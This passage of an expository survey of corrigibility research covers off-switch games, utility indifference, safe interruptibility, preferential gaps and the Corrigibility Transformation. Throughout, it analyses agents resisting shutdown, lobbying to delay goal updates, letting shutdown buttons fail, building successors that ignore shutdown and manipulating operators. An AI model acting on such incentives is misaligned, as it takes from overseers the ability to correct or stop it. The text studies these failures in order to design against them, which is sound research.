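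Even a settled agent with a narrow goal might accept shutdown, since manipulation takes effort and could provoke the intervention it was meant to prevent. Being settled is also a hard condition to meet, and Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such agents are. An agent that knows it sometimes makes mistakes has a reason to value people who can catch them. However, a robot that starts out uncertain can become nearly settled as it learns, and the thresholds in the off-switch game fall as it does.

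### What the game proves about self-preservation

The off-switch game is a counterexample to the claim that every aligned agent must give up self-preservation. The robot in the game would repair a fault that might switch it off at random, because it can do more for the human if it keeps running, but it still lets the human switch it off. An aligned agent can therefore have an instrumental reason to preserve itself and still accept shutdown, as long as its beliefs are sound and the human is reliable enough.

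A small extension of the game shows that a robot can place some terminal value on its own survival and still accept shutdown. Suppose the robot also values its survival at w. In the first example, with a human who makes no mistakes, acting is then worth 1 + w. Waiting is worth 7 + 0.7w, because the human lets the robot continue 70% of the time. The robot waits if w is below 20, which is the size of the loss the human might prevent. If the human errs 10% of the time, the limit falls to about 14.

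A robot with w = 5 therefore accepts the human's decision here, although an agent with the same w refused a shutdown that would have benefited its principal by 3. That agent knew the size of the benefit. The robot in the game has to choose before it knows how large the loss would be, and it can't change its mind after the human has decided. Suppose a bad action would cause a loss of either 3 or 37, with equal probability. The average is still 20, so the robot waits and accepts shutdown in both cases. If it could block the switch after learning that the loss was only 3, it would.

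## Can an agent be made indifferent to being shut down?

The robot in the off-switch game leaves the switch alone because it expects to learn something from the human's decision. A robot that is overconfident, or has the wrong model of what people want, loses that reason. Indifference methods instead change the agent's utility function so that it loses no utility by being shut down, whatever it believes about people.

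*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with a story about a powerful AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A guard sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. This offers little protection, because a clever AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would probably skip that step, because taking control would only complicate its plan.

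Designers could try to make the agent believe that nobody will ever press the shutdown button. Armstrong (2015) rejected this in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* because a false belief could have unpredictable effects in a superintelligence. Designers could also penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button, but it might then look for methods the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for them.

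### The compensating term

Soares and colleagues combine two utility functions: U_N for the agent's normal task, and U_S, which rewards shutting down. As in their first theorem, the agent acts both before and after a possible press. If its first action is a, its utility is

- U_N if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a) if somebody does.

The compensating term f(a) has to make the two cases equally good on average, whatever the first action was:

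E[U_N | no press, a] = E[U_S | press, a] + f(a).

Therefore

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does. The compensation is 10 − 2 = 8, which makes a press worth 2 + 8 = 10. Without the compensation, hiding the button to cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10% would raise the agent's expected utility from 6 to 9.2. With it, the expected utility is 10 either way, so the agent won't hide the button if doing so reduces its utility even slightly.

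The agent still shuts down after a press, because shutting down scores highest under U_S and the compensation doesn't change that. By then f(a) is fixed at 8, and adding 8 to every remaining option doesn't change which one is best.

The method also works for an agent that places terminal value on its own survival. If U_N includes a bonus of w = 5 for running, the agent expects 15 without a press, and the compensation rises to 13. The agent is again indifferent to whether the button is pressed, and it shuts down after a press because U_S doesn't include the bonus. It would still protect itself from thieves and flat batteries, since it gets no compensation for those.

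### What the indifferent agent neglects

Soares and colleagues prove that, before observing the button, this agent behaves exactly like one that pursues U_N and is certain nobody will press it. The agent only partly meets their five requirements.

| Requirement | Does the indifferent agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Shut down after a press | Yes |
| Have no reason to prevent a press | Only in part: it may prevent presses that would follow good news |
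| Have no reason to cause a press | Only in part: it may arrange presses that follow bad news |
| Build only successors that obey the button | No |
| Otherwise pursue the normal task | Yes, but it plans as if no press will come |

Suppose the button's battery is running low and replacing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent expects a utility of 9.9 if it replaces the battery and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the button fail. Armstrong (2015) acknowledges that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button for raw materials, and concludes that indifference must be combined with "more active measures".

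The problem with successors is similar. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose making the machines stop when someone presses the button would lower the agent's utility by 0.1, and leaving them running after a press would be a disaster, with a U_S value of −100.

| | No press | Press, before compensation | Compensation | Press, after compensation |
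|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that stop | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines that don't stop | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent builds machines that keep running after it is shut down. Making U_S penalize this more harshly doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the compensation rises to offset the larger penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up its ability to shut down for any gain on its normal task, however small.

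The table's second and third rows refer to a stranger failure. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average utility without a press is 10. The compensation raises the value of a press to 10 too, so the agent builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

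An agent that couldn't reach its shutdown button might plan to do something destructive after bad news so that people would press the button. Conversely, if people tend to shut the agent down when it gets what its flawed goal counts as good news, the agent has an incentive to change those people.

Soares and colleagues suggest that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. The agent would then ask how the toss would go if nobody pressed the button, instead of inferring how it went from the fact that nobody pressed it. They consider the successor problem harder to fix, because the agent's belief that it will be compensated for any damage is central to the method.

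### Compensation for a changed goal

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the method to an agent whose goal people can replace many times, including with the goal of switching itself off. A fixed outer reward function rewards the agent for following whichever goal people uploaded last. When they upload a new one, the outer function adds a balancing term equal to the value of continuing under the old goal minus the value of continuing under the new one.

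In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars per step. A petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After six steps, people decide that petrol cars are harmful and change their value to −2. Ignoring discounting, the remaining 19 steps would have been worth 19 × 20 = 380 under the old goal and are worth 19 × 10 = 190 under the new one. The balancing term is therefore the difference, 190, and the agent's total is 500 with or without the update.

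The agent can also build nine petrol cars in a step and use the spare resources to lobby people to postpone the update. Without the balancing term, it gains 10 and loses 2 from a one-step delay. With the term, it loses 2 by lobbying and gains nothing. In Holtman's simulations, adding the term stopped all lobbying by the agent, which otherwise lobbied whenever it had any influence.

Lobbying returned in Holtman's second simulation, where people would sabotage the petrol machinery if the factory kept making petrol cars after the update. The agent with the balancing term always obeys updates, so it never triggers the sabotage. But the term depends on an imaginary future in which the agent keeps its old goal, and in that future the sabotage does happen. This reduces the compensation, so at moderate levels of influence the agent lobbied to delay the update. At high levels it didn't lobby, because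 the imaginary agent could hold off the saboteurs until the end.

Holtman's agent also plans as if its current goal will never change. In another simulation, it could pause production once to build extra equipment for making petrol cars. When the chance came just before the update, it built the equipment and never used it. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an office that keeps awarding solar subsidies under the old rules until the day the policy changes. This planning is wasteful, but it also keeps the agent from lobbying, since an agent that ignores a coming change has no reason to fight it.

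### Learning from interruptions

Compensation applies to agents that plan with a known utility function. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), study agents that learn by trial and error. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, people shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, carrying boxes brings about 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors.

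In their solution, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy. At each step, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as "stop moving", with probability θ × I, and its own policy otherwise. The value of I depends on the situation and is 1 when, for example, someone has pressed the button, while θ is the chance that the interruption then takes effect.

The agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, for any I and any interruption policy, θ can rise to 1 over time while the agent still learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. θ has to start below 1 because constant interruptions could keep the agent from exploring. This means some interruptions fail, which is a serious drawback in an emergency button. In one schedule that works, an interruption fails with probability 1/√n after n visits to a state, which is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000.

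Whether an agent qualifies depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with two states, which can be pictured as rooms. The agent earns 0.9 per step by staying in the first room. It earns 1 for moving to the second room and 1 for every step it stays there. But people interrupt it in the second room and send it back without a reward. The discount factor is 0.5. If interruptions almost always succeed, the two methods arrive at roughly these values in the first room:

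| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.8 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45 |

Q-learning values the second room at 2, as if the agent could stay there, so the agent keeps going in. Sarsa learns from the forced return and values the room at 0.9, so the agent stays in the first room, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by making Sarsa learn from an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

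The proof depends on treating the interruption as part of the agent rather than its environment. If the robot instead saw shutdown as a state of the world that brings no reward, Q-learning would teach it to avoid shutdown like any other bad state. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that the approach excludes environments whose states include the agent itself or the shutdown signal. The coffee robot's environment is excluded because the robot can see its owner reaching for the remote. The Q-learning proof also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a permanent shutdown.

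Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as an hour-long shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. People would want the agent to prepare for these shutdowns, but it won't if it acts as if they will never happen again.

### An informed human and a harmless shutdown

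An agent that doesn't resist shutdown can still leave people worse off. Carey and Everitt rule this out on average by combining three conditions: obedience, vigilance and caution. They write obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 means that the agent and everything it has built shut down. The "do" means that someone sets the request to "shut down" from outside, so the agent must be ready to obey even a request that would never normally come. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever it looks better on the evidence they can observe.

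Caution makes shutdown harmless to the human. Without it, an agent could obey every order and keep its human well informed, yet make itself so indispensable that switching it off would harm that person.

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference makes an agent vigilance-preserving, cautious and obedient to the requests it actually receives, but only under strong assumptions. The agent pursues its normal task as if no request will come, and what it does must happen to leave the human vigilant and the agent still able to obey. Shutdown must also be harmless whatever the agent does, and both possible instructions must always have some chance of occurring. The construction agent violates the assumption that it can still obey when it builds machines that can't stop.

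They also analyse a variant called causal indifference, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent imagines that someone sets the request from outside, once to "continue" and once to "shut down", and maximises the sum of its utilities in the two cases:

E[U_N | do(continue)] + E[U_S | do(shut down)].

In the construction example, machines that stop are worth 9.9 + 2 = 11.9 and machines that don't are worth 10 − 100 = −90, so the agent now builds machines that stop. The coin trick also fails, because if someone sets the button to stay unpressed, the coin still lands heads only half the time and the arm adds nothing.

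Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to prepare for a request, but not to help people make the right one. Carey and Everitt give an example in which the agent earns slightly more by manipulating its operator, who then sometimes fails to request shutdown when it is needed. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator and obey whatever request follows. The operator's average utility is −1/4, so shutting down would have been better.

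Designers could instead impose the three conditions directly and let the agent maximise its reward within them. Carey and Everitt prove that this works whenever some policy meets all three. However, vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could have the agent maximise it instead. The conditions also allow some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the cure outweighs the harm.

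### Wanting shutdown to remain possible

Making an agent indifferent can provably remove any incentive to resist a press of its shutdown switch, at least where the agent can't exploit the condition that nobody presses it. But an indifferent agent need not care whether people can still shut it down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the goal to include this care as well. The AI should want the switch to keep existing and working, even if it could modify itself, and should have no wish to prevent or cause the switch's use.

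Nayebi gives the agent a separate reason to keep the switch working. One of the five ranked reward functions penalises any change in the agent's estimate of the probability that the switch works. If the agent lets a working switch fail, this probability drops from 1 to 0 and the agent loses a point. Nayebi weights the functions so that no gain on the task can make up for that loss, let alone a gain of 0.1. But in the single-round version, the formula penalises changes in both directions, so an agent that found its switch broken would lose a point for repairing it.

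In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) proves that an agent can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, including the one on successors, in a large class of model worlds without hostile forces. This is more than Soares and colleagues thought their own method could achieve. The agent has an incentive to protect the key parts of the mechanism that makes it correctable, so it still preserves part of itself, and people rely on it to do so. This protection has limits, and Holtman (2020) warns that an agent might still take apart the physical terminal through which people update its goal, to use the components as spare parts.

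## Can an agent without preferences about how long it runs still be useful?

Indifference methods require the agent to value shutting down and continuing exactly equally, and a small change can upset that balance. Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if one of the runs gets slightly better.

This kind of agent needs incomplete preferences. Someone offered either of two identical $10 notes is indifferent between them, and indifference disappears as soon as one option improves. If a dollar comes with one of the notes, they take that one. But someone who can't choose between a job as a teacher and a job as a nurse, each paying $50,000, probably still can't choose if teaching pays an extra $100 a year. Philosophers call such an improvement a sweetening, and a lack of preference that can survive one is a preferential gap. An agent's preferences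 are incomplete if they contain at least one such gap.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The length of a trajectory is the time until the agent is told to shut down. The condition has two parts:

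1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

A fact-finding agent that satisfies POST prefers five facts to three in a run of ten steps. But it picks at random between a ten-step run with five facts and a twenty-step run with 50. Thornley's theorems about useful agents and shutdown buttons assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to this agent.

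Outside a simple model, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, and resisting shutdown only changes how likely it is to run for a given time. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about making paperclips and can either allow a shutdown or spend effort resisting it.

| | Chance of a short run | Paperclips in a short run | Chance of a long run | Paperclips in a long run | Average |
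|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown, even though, for any given length of run, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting. Thornley wants the agent to compare options separately for each length instead. The rule, called Neutrality, applies to options that could lead to the same set of lengths. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for at least one, the agent always chooses it over the other. Thornley called a similar rule Timestep Dominance in earlier work.

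### The premises between POST and shutdown

POST is about certain outcomes and Neutrality is about gambles, so the proof needs more premises. Three of them extend POST to lotteries:

- **Negative Dominance.** If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.
- **Acyclicity.** The agent's preferences never go round in a circle.
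- **Non-Arbitrariness.** If the agent has any preference between lotteries whose possible lengths only partly overlap, it also prefers any gamble that gives a better result in nearly every case and a worse one in none.

The first premise rules out preferences between lotteries that have no lengths in common, and the other two rule out preferences between lotteries that share only some of their lengths. To see why, we can imagine an agent that earns money and faces six gambles, each with three equally likely cases. For simplicity, we count two cases out of three as "nearly every case".

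| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short, $3 | Short, $3 | Short, $3 |
| B | Short, $2 | Short, $2 | Long, $5 |
| C | Short, $1 | Long, $4 | Long, $4 |
| D | Long, $3 | Long, $3 | Long, $3 |
| E | Short, $5 | Long, $2 | Long, $2 |
| F | Short, $4 | Short, $4 | Long, $1 |

In the first two cases, A pays more than B for the same length. In the third case, the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference. Non-Arbitrariness then requires it to prefer A to B. The same reasoning makes it prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. These preferences form a circle, so the agent can't have preferences of this kind. With more cases, the proof works for stricter meanings of "nearly every".

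The next premise is that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. For example, someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream a spinning wheel picks won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Resisting shutdown means giving something up to shift probability from short runs to long ones. The agent has no preference between those, so neutrality follows.

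Thornley argues that an agent that picks run lengths at random would not also resist shutdown at random. Thornley's reason is that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero, because it could then never change its mind about that length. Allowing and resisting shutdown therefore always lead to the same set of possible lengths with different probabilities, so Neutrality applies to them.

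The last step assumes that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one, and that resisting shutdown leaves it worse off at some run length and better off at none. The second assumption is usually true, because effort spent on resistance can't go into making paperclips. Thornley discusses two exceptions. An agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the best site. People could guard against this by installing several off switches. An agent might also treat surviving as evidence of its own power. If that leads it to expect 10 paperclips rather than 2 from a long run after resisting, then resisting is better for long runs and allowing shutdown is better for short ones, so Neutrality doesn't determine which it chooses.

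Thornley replies that surviving after barely trying to would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In the example, that effort raises its chance of running for a long time from 10% to 10.01%.

### How such an agent works

Most useful projects require giving up something early for a larger gain later, and Neutrality alone doesn't determine what the agent does about them. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, from further premises, including that the agent maximises expected utility among runs of the same length. Under this rule, the agent adds up an option's expected utility given each possible length, ignoring how likely the option makes each length.

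Suppose the agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the $1 now earns $1 in a short run and $1 in a long run, for a total of $2. Waiting earns nothing in a short run and $3 in a long run, for a total of $3, so the agent waits. Designers can also scale the utilities so that the agent acts as if short runs were rare.

The agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die. They would still save money and look after their health, but they wouldn't try to live longer. Such a robot also avoids traffic, because being hit by a car doesn't count as a shutdown. If it will be shut down at step 5 whatever it does, stepping into the road might give it a 50% chance of 4 units of utility and a 50% chance of none, for an average of 2. Waiting for a gap takes one step and yields 3 units, so it waits.

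The same person might also take foolish risks, and so might the agent. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can work for $1, with a 1% chance of then being shut down, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100. Working brings in about $100 on average and stealing about $3. But stealing pays $1 more than working whether the run is short or long, so the agent steals.

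Thornley points out that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft. That is a good answer for mistakes that people notice and can repair, but it is less reassuring for actions that do permanent damage.

Hudson objects that such an agent mishandles small chances of surviving a shutdown command. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of failing. The agent can spend its last step finishing a report worth 5, or preparing for later work worth 20 if it survives. If it gives equal weight to the run that ends now and the run that continues, finishing the report scores 5 + 5 = 10 and preparing scores 0 + 20 = 20. The agent therefore prepares, although preparing is worth only 0.2 on average and the report is worth 5. Designers could give long runs less weight, but a weight that suits a 1% chance of survival would be wrong on an ordinary day. They might instead train the agent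 to value later work less once a command has arrived.

### Do incomplete preferences last?

An older objection is that incomplete preferences lead to bad choices. Suppose the fact-finding agent expects a long run in which it will find five facts. Someone offers to swap this for a short run with three facts, and then to swap that for a long run with four. The agent has no preference between the two options in either swap, so it may accept both. If it does, it ends up with one fact fewer than if it had refused both. Decision theorists call accepting both swaps a dominated strategy.

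John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences either accept dominated strategies or tend to complete their preferences over time. If our agent made a lasting commitment to favour long runs, it would avoid the bad swaps but have a reason to resist shutdown.

Sami Petersen replied in the same year with theorems about a rule for choosing plans. The agent never follows a plan if it prefers another that it could have followed from the start. For example, if it has given up five facts in a long run, it later refuses four. The agent avoids dominated strategies, and Petersen proves limits on how far the rule makes it act as if its preferences were complete. These results show that a competent agent doesn't have to complete its preferences. They don't show whether training would produce an agent that follows the rule.

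A related problem affects Neutrality itself. Thornley describes an agent that will earn $2 before a possible shutdown. A coin toss decides whether it could earn another $3 or nothing by running longer. If there is nothing more to earn, people will let the agent keep running. If there is another $3 to earn, there is a 0.8 probability that they will shut the agent down before it can earn it. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that lowers this probability to 0.2.

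The robot doesn't change the $2 from a short run, but more of the long runs now include the extra $3, so the average for a long run rises from $2.50 to about $3.33. If the robot costs nothing, the agent builds it. If both lengths count equally, Neutrality+ makes the agent willing to pay up to about $0.42 for it. So the agent will pay to have something else resist shutdown later, although it wouldn't pay to resist once it had seen the coin. Thornley expects such commitments to be expensive in practice, and he expects the agent to make cheap ones openly, so people could notice and shut it down.

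POST also doesn't guarantee that any agents the original agent builds will accept shutdown. Exact copies would share the original's preferences, though, and Thornley thinks it would be hard for the agent to make capable successors that didn't.

### Training and measuring the agents

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained agents in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time to collect coins. Each map has a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same map many times without being able to tell one round from another, and it earns less for run lengths it has already chosen often. In round i, its reward for a coin of value c is

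λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is how often it has already chosen this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and the experiments used 0.9.

Suppose the agent can choose a short run or a long one, and it chose the short one in the first two rounds. In the third, another short run multiplies its reward by 0.9, and a long run multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agent would earn most by alternating, but it can't tell which round it is in. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much reward as that length allows.

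They measure the result with two scores. The Neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability that it chooses length l. An even split between two lengths scores 1 bit. A split of 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47, and an agent that always chooses the same length scores 0.

The Usefulness score is the average share of coins the agent collects, out of those it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. For example, an agent that chooses short and long runs equally often, and collects half the available coins in short runs and all of them in long runs, scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

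In the main gridworld, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. Agents with an ordinary reward pressed it almost every time and scored 0.20 for Neutrality and 0.94 for Usefulness. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99 for Neutrality and 0.90 for Usefulness. They learned about as quickly as the ordinary agents, which Thornley and colleagues take as early evidence that making agents shutdownable may require little extra training.

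Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved from simple tables of actions to neural networks, which they trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. The October 2026 version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports these averages on maps the agents had never seen:

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
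| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |

Usefulness rose by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents had done better on the training maps, so the gain probably arose because random choice kept the other agents from memorising those maps.

The researchers also fine-tuned four language models on written choices between shutdown times. The models learned to vary their choices, with Neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88. The harder test was whether they would then stop accepting lower quality in order to influence shutdown. In one example, a model writing a speech could request extra computing priority. This raised its chance of a long run from 35% to 70% but lowered the speech's quality by 2 points whether the run was long or short. The expected score still rose from 5.45 to 5.90, but Neutrality requires the model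 to decline. The table shows how often each model made such trades.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small gains, ordinary reward | Small gains, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The new reward lowered the rate in every model. Added randomness doesn't seem to explain this, because the models still nearly always acted sensibly when influencing shutdown was better or worse on every count. But a neutral model would never give something up to influence shutdown, and these models still did so in at least 66% of their answers on the main test. They had learned much of POST without learning most of what is supposed to follow from it. Either they satisfied POST too loosely, or they failed to satisfy one of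 the other premises, such as being unwilling to give something up for a shift between things they have no preference between.

### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects that the Usefulness score leaves out the main loss. Longer runs often let an agent do more good, and an agent trained this way ignores that. Suppose a short run brings 1 coin and a long one 100. An agent that always extends its run collects 100, and one that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5, yet both have a perfect Usefulness score. In the main gridworld of Thornley and colleagues, the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one, so an even split between the two gives up about a sixth of the total value. Their claim that the method has only a small drawback is about training time, so it doesn't answer this objection.

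Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that they will be better off keeping the money whether or not they go to jail. The tax dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case and replies that the reasoning fails only for someone who prefers paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail. An agent that satisfies POST has no such preference between a long run and a short one.

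That reply defends the agent's consistency, but the user may well prefer the longer run. The loss to the user matters less if people decide how long the agent runs, because they can give it more time themselves. In the speech example, a person could grant the extra priority without being asked. The loss is larger when only the agent knows that more time would help, or when it has to act to get that time.

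The agent does give up one kind of self-preservation, because it won't spend resources to change when people shut it down. Unlike Mao's indifferent agent, it gives this up even when survival would serve its goal. It still protects itself from being hit by cars. A bonus for each step before shutdown wouldn't change its choices between runs of the same length, because both would earn the same bonus. Under POST, it also can't act on the difference in bonus between runs of different lengths.

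A self-driving car that is neutral about how long it runs could be dangerous on the motorway, because it would have no reason to give anything up to delay a mistaken shutdown until it had stopped safely. Its designers would have to make the off switch start a safe stop.

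## Can a goal be rewritten so that accepting correction always pays?

Thornley's agents accept shutdown because they have no preference between a short run and a long one. Hudson instead changes what the agent is rewarded for, while its original goal still guides its actions. The method, called the Corrigibility Transformation, appeared in October 2025, and Hudson revised it in August 2026. It turns a goal such as fetching coffee into a version in which accepting correction scores higher than resisting it.

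In Hudson's model, a goal consists of a reward function and a discount factor. People can replace an agent's goal, and shutting the agent down amounts to giving it the goal of stopping immediately. A goal is basic if its rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has. "Fetch coffee" is basic, but "fetch coffee and go on wanting to" is not, because it also rewards the agent for keeping its goal. The blog post *Defining corrigible and useful goals* presents a simpler model that covers only shutdown. In that model, a basic goal depends only on the outside world and the agent's actions, so adding a bonus w for staying switched on would make a goal non-basic.

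People change the goal by sending signals through designated channels, such as a shutdown button or a spoken code phrase. To define corrigibility, Hudson compares the real world with one in which some or all of these signals arrive but leave the goal unchanged. A goal is corrigible if the same actions are optimal in both worlds, no matter in which situations the signals fail to change the goal. The coffee robot fails this test because it has a reason to jam a signal only if the signal would work.

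### How the transformation works

Suppose a robot can take a direct route, on which people may signal it to stop, or a detour on which it first disables the signal. Under its original goal, the direct route is worth 10 if the robot can ignore the signal and 6 if it has to obey. The detour is worth 9 either way. Designers apply the transformation in four steps:

1. They let the robot refuse any signal at no cost, a choice it makes along with each action. The shutdown button becomes, in effect, a "Please Shut Down" button.
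2. They score each action by the total reward the robot could expect under its original goal if it refused any signal. The score is the same whether or not the robot actually refuses.
3. They set the discount factor to 0, so the robot cares only about the score of its current action.
4. They add a small bonus δ for choosing to accept signals.

In symbols, the new reward for action a in state s is

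Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the robot accepts signals, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it doesn't,

where Q is the expected discounted reward under the original goal.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse signals | 10 | 10 |
| Detour, refuse signals | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept signals | 9 | 9 + δ |
| Direct route, accept signals | 6 | 10 + δ |

The robot now takes the direct route and accepts the signal if it comes. Any positive δ is enough, because it only has to break the tie between accepting and refusing. The robot gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a signal arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

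Giving a robot the power to refuse in order to make it obey may seem odd, but it removes the robot's reason to take the detour. If the robot had to obey every signal that reached it, the detour would be its best choice under the original goal, scoring 9 against 6. Once it can refuse without penalty, the detour only wastes effort and no longer scores higher.

The refusal has to work fairly reliably. If it failed a fraction f of the time, the direct route would score 10 − 4f, which is less than 9 when f is above 25%. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* suggests that designers could address this by predicting the reward as if the refusal will succeed.

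Looking only one step ahead matters because a robot that cared about later scores would lose them if people changed its goal. It also matters that the robot receives its score after it chooses an action but before the action takes effect, because this keeps it from raising the score by tampering with its own beliefs or goal. Hudson's scores resemble the compensation in utility indifference, but the coin trick doesn't work on them because refusing a signal doesn't make tails any less likely. Building an arm to press the button after tails therefore adds nothing.

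### What the main theorem guarantees

Hudson proves in Theorem 3.1 that the transformed goal is corrigible whenever the original goal is basic. The theorem also states that, under a further condition, an agent with the transformed goal can take the same physical actions as an agent that has the original goal and can refuse signals without penalty. It then gets the same expected reward, as measured by the original goal, until the first signal arrives. Hudson also proves that, under the same condition, no other corrigible goal would serve the original one better.

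The condition is that the effects of an action don't depend on the agent's goal, except for the chance that the goal stays the same. The condition fails if people react to the goal itself. Hudson expects such reactions to favour corrigible agents, since people may cooperate with them more readily. But they could also put corrigible agents at a disadvantage. For example, a thief might prefer to rob a robot that stops when anyone speaks the code phrase.

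The theorem guarantees that the agent never chooses an action in order to avoid a signal, but not that signals will keep working. The scores are calculated as if the robot refuses all signals, so a working button adds nothing to them. Like the indifferent agent, the robot would let the button's battery die to save a little effort, and it would still meet Hudson's definition of corrigibility. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and advises designers to make the signal channels hard to disrupt.

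Hudson extends the method to agents that build other agents. The first agent gets the power to refuse signals on behalf of all its descendants, so it gains nothing by making them resistant. It also receives a penalty for creating an agent that isn't corrigible. If the original scores range from 0 to 10, any penalty above 10 outweighs every possible gain. This assumes designers can list the actions that create such agents, and Hudson has no general definition of creating an agent.

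### Overriding an agent partway through an action

People sometimes need to override an agent before it finishes an action. For example, a self-driving car that pulls out to overtake into oncoming traffic should let its passenger intervene immediately. The transformed goals are interruptible, Hudson's term for goals that are corrigible and also give the agent no reason to avoid being overridden mid-action.

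Under Theorem 3.5, every interruptible goal is non-consequentialist if the agent's set of actions is rich enough. Roughly, this means that the reward for an action doesn't depend on what actually follows from it. The transformed goal is non-consequentialist because its reward is a prediction that the agent receives before it acts.

The proof depends on what happens when people override the agent. Suppose they override each of two actions 40% of the time. In the 60% of cases without an override, action A always gives a result worth 10, while action B gives 10 in 50% of all cases and 6 in the other 10%. These cases contribute 6 to the average for A and 5.6 to the average for B. An agent that cares about results would therefore choose A, unless the overridden cases turned out better under B by more than 1 on average. Its choice would depend on what happens after an override, and an interruptible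 goal doesn't allow that.

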